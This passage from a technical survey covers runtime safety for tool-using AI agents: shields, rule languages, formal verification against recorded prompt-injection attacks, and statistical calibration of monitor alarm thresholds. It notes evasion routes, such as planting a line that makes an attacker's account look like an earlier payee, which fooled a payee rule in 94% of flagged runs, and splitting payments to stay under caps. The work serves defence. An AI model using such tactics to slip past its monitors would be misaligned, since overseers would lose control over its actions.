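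The check is then a search through finitely many states. Its memory use grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule, although it may take a very long time in the worst case. The daily reset is not a problem, because each day gets a new total and no counter has to decrease.

Small additions can take a rule outside this class. Examples include allowing refunds to reduce a total, or adding a condition such as "never pay supplier A more than supplier B". Comparing two counters causes the same problem as letting one fall, because the difference between two rising counters can go up and down. A checker may still be able to analyse a particular rule outside the class, but it is no longer guaranteed to reach an answer.

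### Shields in reinforcement learning

In 2015, Bloem and colleagues introduced the idea of generating a shield from a rule and attaching it to a running system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* adapts this idea to systems that learn by trial and error. The shield can go before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

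Shielding a physical system takes more foresight than shielding the email assistant, because doing nothing can also be dangerous. The paper's example is a hot water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The controller must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds, so if it opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank may reach 100 litres before the controller can close it again. The shield therefore has to block the controller from opening the valve while the level is still acceptable.

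To find such points of no return, the method treats control as a game in which the environment chooses the worst flows that a model of the tank permits and the controller chooses the valve setting. An algorithm finds which of the game's 602 states let the controller stay safe forever, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of them. In this example, the shield never lets the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The guarantee holds only if the model is right about the tank, so an inflow that the model doesn't permit, such as 3 litres per second, would invalidate it. The assistant's shield doesn't need such a model, because refusing an email or a transfer can never break any of its three rules.

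*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to environments where chance plays a part and no action is entirely safe. For each action, the shield computes the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve after taking it, then blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. If the shield tolerates up to twice the lowest risk, it permits risks up to 2% when the safest action has a 1% risk, and up to 60% when the safest action has a 30% risk. The limit is relative because a fixed one could leave the agent with no permitted action.

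This approach no longer guarantees that the agent will never break a rule. Each risk figure assumes that the agent always chooses the safest action afterward, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. They tested a shield that looked ten steps ahead in Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

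### Rule systems for language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) brought rule enforcement to language-model agents with a small language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. In one example, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or tell the language model to reconsider, although that leaves the decision to a fallible model.

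With these rules in place, a simulated household robot completed none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Another set of rules covered 25 kinds of risky code. A coding agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs they let through, 58 did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. A manual review judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless.

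These results show that the language can express useful rules. They are weaker evidence that the rules would catch risks nobody foresaw, because the researchers had descriptions of the tested risks when they wrote the rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot's rules from 25 examples, the rules caught 71% of the hazards in other tasks.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automates more of the process. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. While the agent works, other models and tools check whether each condition in a rule holds. Some of the extracted rules may be wrong, so the system gives each one a learned weight and allows an action only if the weighted result is high enough.

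ShieldAgent is thus closer to a judge with a threshold than to a shield. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs and identified 90.1% of the rules that unsafe runs had violated. When it monitored a live web agent on the software platform GitLab, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. It did better than rival monitors, but about half of the successful tasks still broke a policy. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) call both AgentSpec and ShieldAgent "largely reactive" and propose forecasting violations with a Markov chain instead.

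### Formal rules against recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested formal rules on attacks that other researchers had recorded. They fed the tool calls from those attacks to MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against rules written in temporal logic. No agent ran during the study, so the results show which calls the rules would have flagged but not how an agent would have reacted to a block.

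The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, paying, sending data out, or changing settings. From AgentDojo, they used 123 harmless runs and 6,680 runs in which GPT-4o faced hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded in 1,931 of those 6,680 runs. They also used 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of innocent-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one.

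On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful final call in 347 cases, or 71.8%. Two other monitoring programs, one with a computer-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347, so software bugs probably didn't cause the misses. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

The false alarm rate is so high because the user in the recorded AgentDojo runs sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. A rule against unapproved payments therefore forbids all payments, and a simple list of keywords would have produced the same results.

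More specific rules did better. One flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in structured account data, and another applies the same idea to email recipients.

| Rule | AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five general rules | All | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Any of the five general rules | Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
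| Payment without approval | Banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | Banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Sending data out without approval | Workspace | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | Workspace | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The 24.0% is only six of 25 harmless runs, but the payee rule also reduced false alarms in a larger sample, removing 75 across 700 harmless banking runs by various models. The detection rates may be somewhat too high, because a run counted as detected if a rule fired on any of its calls, including calls that belonged to the user's legitimate task.

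The payee rule could also be fooled. When the researchers planted a line that presented the attacker's account as an earlier payee, the rule missed 94% of the 403 attacked banking runs it had previously flagged. The same trick worked on 99% of the flagged email runs. The researchers then changed the rules to trust a payee or recipient only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. This defeated every planted line without changing the detection or false alarm rates. The change would not stop an attacker who could tamper with the lookup tool's answers.

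Approval rules may work better where the user stays in the conversation. Kekatos and colleagues looked at 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the change. τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many the rules would catch.

### What the shield has to know

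The planted payee illustrates a limit of every shield. The proof assumes that the facts the shield reads are true. Even the transfer cap depends on identifying recipients correctly. A supplier with two bank accounts can receive €2,000 a day if the shield treats each account as a separate recipient.

A rule has no record to consult when checking for personal data. AgentSpec gives "contains sensitive information" as an example of a condition, alongside simpler ones such as whether a command deletes files. The two conditions look alike in a rule, but checking for sensitive information requires a judge that can make mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues had the same problem on R-Judge, a benchmark in which most unsafe runs are unsafe because of the meaning of the text, as with privacy leaks or bad advice. Their five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe runs and 16.3% of the safe ones.

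Formal rules can still govern many harmful actions without any judgement about meaning. The rules that Ray proves analysable include spending caps, rate limits, revocation and "log in before access", which together cover much of what can go wrong with money and accounts. A team can also replace a vague question with a stricter factual one. AgentSpec's robot checks a list of objects that may get wet instead of asking a model whether pouring water somewhere is dangerous. The email assistant could likewise follow the rule "no email to an unapproved address unless the user agrees", which would have caught the employee's home address at step 14. But this rule would also interrupt the user for every harmless email to a new supplier, and users who see many such questions may stop reading them.

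This reply is convincing for limiting damage, but less so for preventing it. With 20 tool calls, a hijacked assistant could send €1,000 to each of 20 accounts without exceeding the cap on any of them. A second cap on the day's total spending would reduce the loss, but neither cap would stop payment of a fraudulent invoice that stayed within the limits.

Facts can also reduce the number of decisions that need a judge. An email to an approved address cannot break the personal-data rule, whatever it contains, so a shield can let it through. The judge then scores only emails to other addresses.

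## Calibrating an alarm threshold on whole runs

Emails to unapproved addresses still need a judge, and the judge needs a threshold. To find one with a guaranteed false alarm rate, a team starts from runs that the assistant completed without a monitor. People label each run good or bad, and the team keeps the $n$ good ones as its calibration set. It then reduces each good run to its largest score,

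$$M_i = \max(S_{i,1}, S_{i,2}, \dots, S_{i,T_i}),$$

where $S_{i,t}$ is the judge's score at step $t$ of run $i$ and $T_i$ is the number of steps. A monitor with threshold λ raises an alarm at some point in run $i$ exactly when $M_i$ is above λ. The team therefore only has to choose a cut-off for a list of $n$ numbers.

Suppose a team has 200 good runs and tolerates a false alarm rate α of 5%. If ten of the runs exceed the threshold, the false alarm rate on the calibration set is exactly 5%. On new runs it would average about 5.5%, because the team chose the threshold to suit these 200. Conformal risk control lets at most nine of the runs trigger an alarm, and a PAC rule with δ at 5% lets at most four.

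The team must finalize the judge before looking at the calibration runs. If the team adjusts the judge's prompt until these 200 runs get low scores, the next run is no longer comparable with them and neither guarantee applies.

### The conformal rule

Conformal risk control gives each run a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the threshold. For false alarms, the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if $M_i > \lambda$ and 0 otherwise. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) chooses the smallest threshold that meets a slightly tightened version of the target:

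$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

If $k$ of the $n$ calibration runs trigger an alarm, the condition is $(k+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next run as a false alarm. With 200 runs and α at 5%, $k+1$ can be at most 10.05, so $k$ is 9 and the threshold is the tenth-largest of the 200 scores. This guarantees that $\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha$. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this average is over both the calibration set and the next run.

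The proof compares $\hat\lambda$ with a threshold that nobody could compute in practice. Let $\lambda^*$ be the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ runs, including the next one, is at most α. The next run's loss is never more than 1, so any threshold that satisfies the rule also keeps this average at or below α. Hence $\lambda^* \le \hat\lambda$. The loss never rises as the threshold rises, so the next run's loss at $\hat\lambda$ is no larger than its loss at $\lambda^*$. Finally, $\lambda^*$ does not depend on the order of the $n+1$ runs, and under exchangeability each of them is equally likely to be the last. The expected loss of the last run at $\lambda^*$ is therefore the average over all of them:

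$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\lambda^*)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\lambda^*)\right] \le \alpha.$$

The rule keeps the false alarm probability close to the tolerated level α. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which calibrates a robot monitor on the largest score of each successful episode, notes that the gap between this probability and α is less than $1/(n+1)$. With 200 calibration runs and no ties, the false alarm probability averages 10/201, or about 4.98%.

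The step from $\lambda^*$ to $\hat\lambda$ in the proof requires a monotone loss, meaning one that never rises as the threshold rises. The false-alarm loss is monotone, but some other reasonable losses are not. Suppose a team wants to limit late alarms, so the loss is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm only after the harmful email has gone out, and 0 otherwise. With a low threshold, the alarm comes in time and the loss is 0. With a higher threshold, it comes too late and the loss is 1. With an even higher threshold, there is no alarm and the loss is 0 again.

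Several papers offer ways around this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves in two steps that a monotone loss makes the procedure stable and that stability gives risk control. A procedure that is stable for some other reason can therefore still have a guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) considers a fixed grid of $m$ candidate thresholds and shows that the risk exceeds α by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. With 100 candidates and 1,000 runs, that expression is about 0.07, which is larger than α itself when α is 0.05.

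A safer choice is to test the candidate thresholds one at a time, in an order fixed beforehand, and stop at the first one that the data cannot show to be acceptable. Each test passes an unacceptable threshold with probability at most δ. The team can end up with an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable candidate in the order passes its test, so the probability of this happening is also at most δ. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that this argument does not require the loss to be monotone, though choosing a monotone loss is usually simpler.

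### The PAC rule

The conformal bound holds on average over calibration sets, but the true false alarm rate varies a lot from one set to another. With 200 runs and no ties, about 45% of calibration sets lead to a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 5%, and one set in 20 leads to a rate above 7.7%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this variation to explain why its monitor did not exactly meet its false alarm bound in experiments, where the researchers could run only a few random seeds.

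A PAC rule makes such bad luck rare. Let $r$ be the number of calibration runs that may trigger an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues use a rule equivalent to taking the largest $r$ for which

$$\Pr(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le r) = \sum_{j=0}^{r}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta.$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of alarms in $n$ independent runs if each run has probability α of causing one. With 200 runs and α at 5%, the chance of four or fewer alarms is 2.6% and the chance of five or fewer is 6.2%. With δ at 5%, the rule therefore allows four alarms, and the threshold is the fifth-largest score.

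To see why this works, let $q$ be the smallest value that at most a share α of all good runs exceed. A threshold is too low only if it is below $q$. The chosen threshold is the $(r+1)$th-largest calibration score, so it is below $q$ only if at most $r$ calibration runs score $q$ or higher. Each run scores $q$ or higher with probability at least α. If the runs are independent, the probability that at most $r$ of them do is at most $\Pr(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le r)$, which is at most δ.

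This kind of rule is older than language-model monitors, and Gao traces it to Neyman–Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that limits one type of error while minimising the other. Schirmer and colleagues get the same kind of guarantee from a general upper confidence bound on the average loss, which also works for losses between 0 and 1.

The smallest usable calibration set is one where no run may trigger an alarm. For the conformal rule, this means $1/(n+1) \le \alpha$, or

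$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1 = 19.$$

For the PAC rule, it means $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} = 58.4,$$

so the team needs 59 runs. With α at 1% and δ still at 5%, the minimum sizes are 99 and 299. The table shows how many calibration runs may trigger an alarm when α and δ are both 5%.

| Good runs | Conformal rule | PAC rule |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | No threshold |
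| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 9 | 4 |
| 500 | 24 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 |

To provide its guarantee, the PAC rule allows fewer alarms than the conformal rule, but the gap shrinks as the calibration set grows. It allows a quarter as many alarms with 100 runs and more than three quarters as many with 1,000.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates each task on 19 successful episodes, the minimum for a 5% guarantee. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a threshold from 19 runs has a 38% chance of an actual false alarm rate above 5% and a 14% chance of one above 10%. The paper tests each task on 20 further successes, too few to reliably identify the thresholds with excessive false alarm rates.

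### Steps may depend on each other, but runs may not

Calibration on whole runs suits agents well because both proofs use only one number per run, no matter how the steps produced it. The proofs still hold if the judge gives nearly the same score 20 times in a row, the agent reacts to everything it has read, and runs differ in length.

The binomial calculation assumes that runs are independent, so it doesn't apply if 200 calibration runs consist of ten attempts at each of 20 tasks. A judge that tends to give one task high scores may do so on all ten attempts. The set then provides much less information about new tasks than runs on 200 separate tasks would. The team could keep one run per task, or treat each task as the unit and use the highest score from all its attempts.

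*AEGIS* (2026), by contrast, sets its threshold from single steps of successful runs, aiming for a 10% false alarm rate per step. The paper acknowledges that steps in a run are correlated, so the procedure gives no clean guarantee for a whole run, and it reports measured alarm rates instead.

### Setting the threshold for misses

To bound misses, the team applies the same rules to bad runs but looks for the largest acceptable threshold, because raising λ causes more misses. With 200 bad runs and α at 5%, the conformal rule again allows nine misses and the PAC rule allows four. The minimum sample sizes are also still 19 and 59, but bad runs are much harder to collect. If 1% of runs are bad, a team must label 1,900 runs on average to find 19 bad ones, and 5,900 to find 59.

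A team that wants to bound both errors gets a lower limit on λ from the good runs and an upper limit from the bad ones. Any threshold between them satisfies both guarantees. If the lower limit is above the upper one, say 0.78 and 0.64, no threshold satisfies both guarantees, and the team needs a better judge or a looser target. With PAC rules, each guarantee fails with probability at most δ, so both hold with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

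The right score for a bad run depends on what counts as a miss. Suppose the assistant tries to send three forbidden emails, and the monitor scores them 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4. If any alarm during the run counts as success, the run's score is the largest of these, 0.9. If the monitor blocks individual emails, it has to stop all three, so the run's score is the smallest, 0.4. Ray uses this smallest score to calibrate on whole runs. This method requires people to label each violating step, which takes more work than labelling complete runs.

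If the first alarm ends the run, the monitor must raise it before the first violation takes effect. The relevant number is then the largest score up to and including the first violating step.

### Why per-step targets are expensive

Ray also proves a guarantee from single steps. A run of at most $H$ steps is unsafe only if the monitor lets through a violation at one of them. If the judge misses each violation with probability $\rho$, the union bound gives

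$$\Pr(\text{unsafe run}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \Pr(\text{violation at step } t)\,\rho \le H\rho.$$

To keep the share of unsafe runs below α, the team therefore calibrates the miss rate per violation to α/H. The email assistant has H = 20 steps, so with α at 5% the miss rate is 0.25%. The conformal rule needs $1/0.0025 - 1 = 399$ violating examples, and the threshold must be low enough to catch all of them. A PAC rule with δ at 5% needs 1,197 examples.

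Calibrating on whole runs avoids the factor $H$, so the team can start with 19 runs instead of 399 violating steps. If it has 399 runs, it can allow 19 misses instead of none, which permits a higher threshold and fewer unnecessary blocks.

The union bound is sometimes nearly exact. In Ray's simulation of 20 independent steps, per-step calibration for a 5% target led to 4.86% unsafe runs. The bound is much too cautious if misses cluster or if most steps contain no violation. Even where it is nearly exact, the team still has to establish a per-step miss rate of 0.25%, which takes hundreds of examples.

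A shield can reduce the number of steps that depend on the judge. If it limits the assistant to four emails to unapproved addresses per run and settles every other call by rule, the judge only has to assess those emails. The per-step target then becomes 1.25%, and 79 violating examples are enough for the conformal rule.

Per-step calibration is still useful when a team has collected forbidden emails but no complete runs containing them. The team then has to assume that the forbidden emails in a future run will resemble the collected ones. Whole-run calibration has a stronger requirement, since it depends on having complete runs that resemble future ones.

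### Warnings that arrive early enough

If a person needs time to review the run before the assistant sends an email, an alarm at the moment of sending may be too late. In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) add a warning system to an existing policy and let the user choose how long before a failure the warning must arrive (the lead time). They prove that the rate of failures without a timely warning stays below a limit the user sets, as long as calibration and test episodes are exchangeable.

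The team can build a lead time into the threshold simply by ignoring scores that come too late. Suppose a forbidden email goes out at step 14 and the reviewer needs three steps' notice. The team represents the run by its largest score in the first 11 steps and applies the same rule as before. Early scores usually contain less evidence of a coming failure, so a longer lead time tends to require a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

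Katz and colleagues train the warning system to keep false alarms low. In small simulated environments where they could calculate the best possible false alarm rate, their system came close to it. They also tested the training method on simulated humanoid walking and on a quadcopter that avoids obstacles. When they deliberately broke exchangeability, the rate of failures without a timely warning rose fairly gradually. This is reassuring for moderate violations, but their proof doesn't cover those cases.

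*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the same idea to aircraft. It counts an unsafe flight as a miss unless the pilot receives an alert at least 0.25 seconds before the failure. In simulation, the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit.

Early warning may be easier for physical systems, because a fall or collision often builds up visibly. A language-model agent may give no sign of trouble until it drafts a forbidden email. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found earlier that monitors reading the first steps of a run could barely predict failure at the task, which suggests that alarms required to sound long before a failure would be less accurate for such agents.

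### Adding up suspicion over a run

The largest score ignores the difference between one mildly suspicious step and many. *ToolChain-CRC* combines all the scores, each between 0 and 1, into

$$S^{\text{traj}} = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-S_t).$$

If each of 20 steps scores 0.05, the largest score is 0.05 but the combined score is 0.64. Combining the scores can reveal a run in which several weak pieces of evidence add up to a bad answer, but it also makes long runs look worse than short ones, even when nothing has gone wrong. The combined score never falls during a run, so comparing it with the threshold after every step flags the same runs as comparing it only at the end.

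ToolChain-CRC accepts a run if the combined score is at most λ. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by retrieving again or asking a person. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run that failed, and 0 otherwise. Accepting more runs can never reduce this loss, so the team takes the largest λ for which the number of accepted failures, plus one, is at most α times $n+1$. Any lower threshold is more cautious and keeps the guarantee, so the team may instead choose one that better balances failures and interventions.

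This loss is an average over all runs, good and bad, so it differs from a miss rate. If only 5% of runs fail, a system that accepts everything meets an 8% target even though it misses every failure. The same is true of Ray's whole-episode guarantee if the calibration set includes runs without violations. A team that wants to catch most bad runs has to calibrate on bad runs alone.

The opposite problem appeared in the hardest of the ToolChain-CRC experiments. A scripted agent retrieved passages from a public reading-comprehension dataset, sometimes used a counting tool, and answered questions. The second half of the test was deliberately harder, and 91% of its retrievals failed. With a target of 8%, the results for that half were:

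| Calibration | Accepted failures |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% |
| Prompt and retrieval | 14.5% |
| Whole run, fixed threshold | 22.9% |
| Whole run, with adjustment for drift | 5.5% |

The fixed threshold has the exact guarantee, but it failed badly because the harder tasks were not exchangeable with the calibration tasks. Only the weighted version, which gave more weight to similar calibration runs, met the target. It did so by intervening on 86.4% of runs, compared with 56.4% for the final-answer threshold. If accepted failures are a share of all runs, as the paper defines them, about 40% of the runs that the weighted version accepted were failures (5.5% of all runs, out of the 13.6% accepted).

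The milder experiments are more favourable. Over 20 repetitions of a simulated tool chain, accepted failures after a change in conditions averaged 11.0% with final-answer calibration and 2.4% with a fixed whole-run threshold. But intervention rates were often high in these experiments too. In a related stress test, where retrieval and tools became less reliable, the fixed whole-run threshold cut accepted failures from 10.4% to 0.4%, while interventions rose from 75.1% to 81.3% of runs. The experiments support calibrating on the whole run, but the agents were simulations or fixed scripts without a language model, so the results are little evidence of how often a real assistant would need help.

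### Guarantees for rare kinds of action

Averages can hide failures in rare but dangerous parts of a tool call. When an agent sends an email, for example, text from a web page may legitimately influence the body, but it should not decide the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) groups the fields of a tool call by role, such as "target" for recipients and accounts, "credential" for passwords and keys, and "content" for text. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intention and the monitor lets it through.

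If a share $p_r$ of all fields has role $r$, then an overall violation rate of at most α guarantees only that

$$V(r) \le \frac{\alpha}{p_r},$$

where $V(r)$ is the violation rate for that role. The bound is exact when all the violations fall on role $r$. In the paper's data, targets make up about 12% of fields, so an overall limit of 1% allows violations in about 8% of them. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool results, the overall violation rate was only 2.9% under a limit of 10%, yet the monitor let through every attacked target field.

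The remedy is to apply the conformal rule to each role separately, with its own threshold and limit. For a role with $n_r$ calibration fields, the lowest limit the rule can support is $1/(n_r+1)$. The calibration sets contained 145 to 531 target fields, depending on which of six language models acted as the agent. That was enough for a 1% limit, and measured violation rates were between 0.0% and 0.3%.

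The separate thresholds achieved this gain but scored only 9.4% to 14.9% on the paper's measure of useful work. Several methods with a single threshold scored higher, up to 43.0%, but exceeded the 1% limit on targets, in one case with a rate of 21.2%. The detector behind these results had access to the text the attacker wanted to insert, so a detector in actual use would probably do worse.

Credentials were too rare to have their own guarantee. Each calibration set contained at most 22, and the lowest limit the data could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. The method therefore pools rare roles into one high-risk group. This restores a guarantee for the group as a whole, but a failure confined to credentials can again go unnoticed in the group's average.

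The basic guarantee counts attacked and harmless fields together, so it depends on how common attacks are. In the benchmarks, attacks affected roughly 85% to 94% of target fields. If they affected only 1% in real use, a 1% limit would hold even if every attack succeeded. Calibrating only on attacked fields, which Rahman and colleagues also propose, avoids this problem.

The other assumption is that fields with the same role are exchangeable, although several may come from one run. If one malicious web page influences the choice of five recipients, they are not five independent examples. The paper acknowledges that its sample sizes may therefore be overstated. A team could combine the paper's approach with whole-run calibration by recording one score per role for each run, such as the highest recipient score in a good run.

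The same method can set a separate threshold for a kind of run, such as Slack tasks, whose false alarm rate in Gao's test was far above the average. But each kind needs its own minimum number of good runs, so ten kinds need at least 190 in total for conformal thresholds at 5%, or 590 for PAC thresholds.

### Valid thresholds that are useless

A small calibration set can make a monitor useless. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 harmless user requests and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo. Each calibration set had only 17 or 18 malicious instructions, so a 5% limit on misses forced every judge to block everything.

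At 10%, the rule could set a nontrivial threshold, but it still had to catch every malicious instruction in the calibration set. The threshold was therefore the lowest score among the 17 or 18 malicious instructions. If the judge gives one of them a low score, the monitor has to block every harmless request that scores at least as high. This is why Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the harmless requests. With 19 malicious instructions, the rule could have ignored the lowest score, so some of the 78% is due to having too little data.

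The rest comes from the judge or from the input it received. The judges read instructions without the surrounding conversation, and some malicious instructions do not look malicious out of context. Gemma's AUROC was 0.81. More data would make the threshold more precise but would not separate overlapping scores.

Ray's smaller test on 60 tool calls shows the effect of the judge more clearly, because it used the same calibration rule and data with four different judges. All four were versions of the language model Qwen2.5, and the limit on misses was 10%.

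| Judge | AUROC | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.53 | 100% |
| 3 billion | 0.92 | 58% |
| 7 billion | 0.98 | 3% |
| 32 billion | 0.998 | 4% |

All four thresholds had the same guarantee, but one monitor would have stopped the assistant from doing anything, while another would hardly have interrupted it. At a 5% limit, even the best of these judges blocked every call because the set again contained too few violations.

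A monitor can also stay so far below its false alarm limit that it misses many failures. Sadhuka and colleagues applied the PAC rule to raw judge scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information. They allowed a false alarm rate of 40%, but the monitor's actual rate was 12%, and it caught only 36% of the failing runs. One likely cause is that the judge, a language model that wrote out a probability after each step, used only a few distinct values. If many runs share the score at the threshold, the monitor can flag either all of them or none, and the rule requires it to flag none. Their own method replaces the raw score with a measure of the evidence accumulated across steps.

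## Raising an alarm during a run

The thresholds in the previous section respond to a run's single most suspicious step. A monitor can also add up the evidence from the whole run so far and decide after each step whether to raise an alarm. This needs a different kind of statistical test, because repeating an ordinary test after every step increases the chance of a false alarm.

### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

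An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when applied once to an amount of data fixed beforehand. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) showed that this chance rises when researchers compare two equally good treatments and repeat the test as patients' results come in.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
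| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The apparent difference between the treatments fluctuates by chance, and exceeding the limit once is enough to cause a false alarm. The figure for 20 tests is lower than the 64.2% for independent steps because each test reuses the earlier data. It still grows with more tests, and with unlimited testing a false alarm is certain.

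Pocock's remedy is to make each test stricter. With 20 tests, a level of 0.75% for each keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. This is less strict than the 0.25% that the union bound requires, but researchers must fix the number of tests in advance, and the calculation relies on a standard statistical model of the data. An agent's run has no fixed length, and its steps depend on each other in ways nobody has modelled.

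### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

Imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets against the hypothesis that the run is good. Before each step, the gambler buys a ticket that pays more if the step looks suspicious and less if it doesn't. The price is the ticket's average payoff in a good run, given everything that has happened so far. The gambler can't go into debt and always reinvests everything. If $M_t$ is the gambler's wealth after step $t$, then in a good run

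$$M_0 = 1, \qquad M_t \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \text{history up to step } t-1] = M_{t-1}.$$

Statisticians call such a process a test martingale. If some bets are worse than fair, the equals sign in the last equation becomes "at most", and the process is a test supermartingale. Ramdas and colleagues treat the gambler's wealth as a direct measure of evidence, since nobody can reliably make money at fair odds. A gambler who has turned €1 into €20 was either very lucky or right that the run is bad.

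An e-process is a more general version that allows for many possible distributions of scores. Good runs need this because paying invoices and searching old emails produce different scores. The gambler can play a separate game against each distribution and count only the smallest fortune. That amount is never more than the wealth in the game against the true distribution, so its average is at most €1 no matter when someone decides to stop.

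Ville's inequality turns the gambler's wealth into an alarm with a guarantee:

$$\Pr(\text{there is a step } t \text{ with } M_t \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

To prove it, suppose the gambler stops playing as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. The average wealth over all good runs is still at most €1. If more than a share $\alpha$ of good runs reached $1/\alpha$, those runs alone would push the average above $\alpha \times 1/\alpha = 1$. A monitor that raises an alarm at €20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the run is. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average.

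### An example with flagged steps

Suppose the email assistant's judge flags every step that scores above 0.6. A flag is evidence of a bad run but does not by itself raise an alarm. In a good run, the chance that the next step gets a flag is at most 5%, whatever has happened before. In a bad run, it is 20%. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 0.20/0.05 = 4 after a flagged step and by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, after an unflagged one.

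If $q$ is the true chance of a flag at the next step of a good run, the average multiplier is

$$4q + 0.842(1-q).$$

This is 1 when $q$ is 5% and less than 1 when $q$ is smaller, so the bets are never better than fair. The calculation uses only the chance of a flag given the history, and that chance may change from step to step in response to anything the agent has done. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves the same for a monitor that watches a series of episodes. The monitor's false alarm bound holds without independence, as long as the conditional rate of events never exceeds the registered limit.

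If the judge flags steps 3, 7 and 9, the evidence falls to 0.71 after two steps, rises to 2.84 at step 3 and drops to 1.69 by step 6. It then rises to 6.77 at step 7 and reaches 22.8 at step 9, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the third flag had come at step 10, the evidence would have reached only 19.2, which is too low for an alarm. In a 20-step run, an alarm requires three flags within the first nine steps, four within the first 18, or five in total.

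A team can't confirm the 5% assumption by measuring the share of steps flagged in good runs. Suppose a harmless but suspicious phrase has a 1.7% chance of turning up at each step, and the judge then flags three steps in a row because the phrase is still in the text it reads. The judge flags about 5% of steps in a long run, but the first flag in each cluster guarantees the next two. Three flags in a row multiply the evidence by 64, and more than 11% of good runs would contain such a cluster early enough to set off an alarm. Ville's inequality allows dependence between steps only if the odds account for it, which is hard to achieve when the judge rereads the same history at every step.

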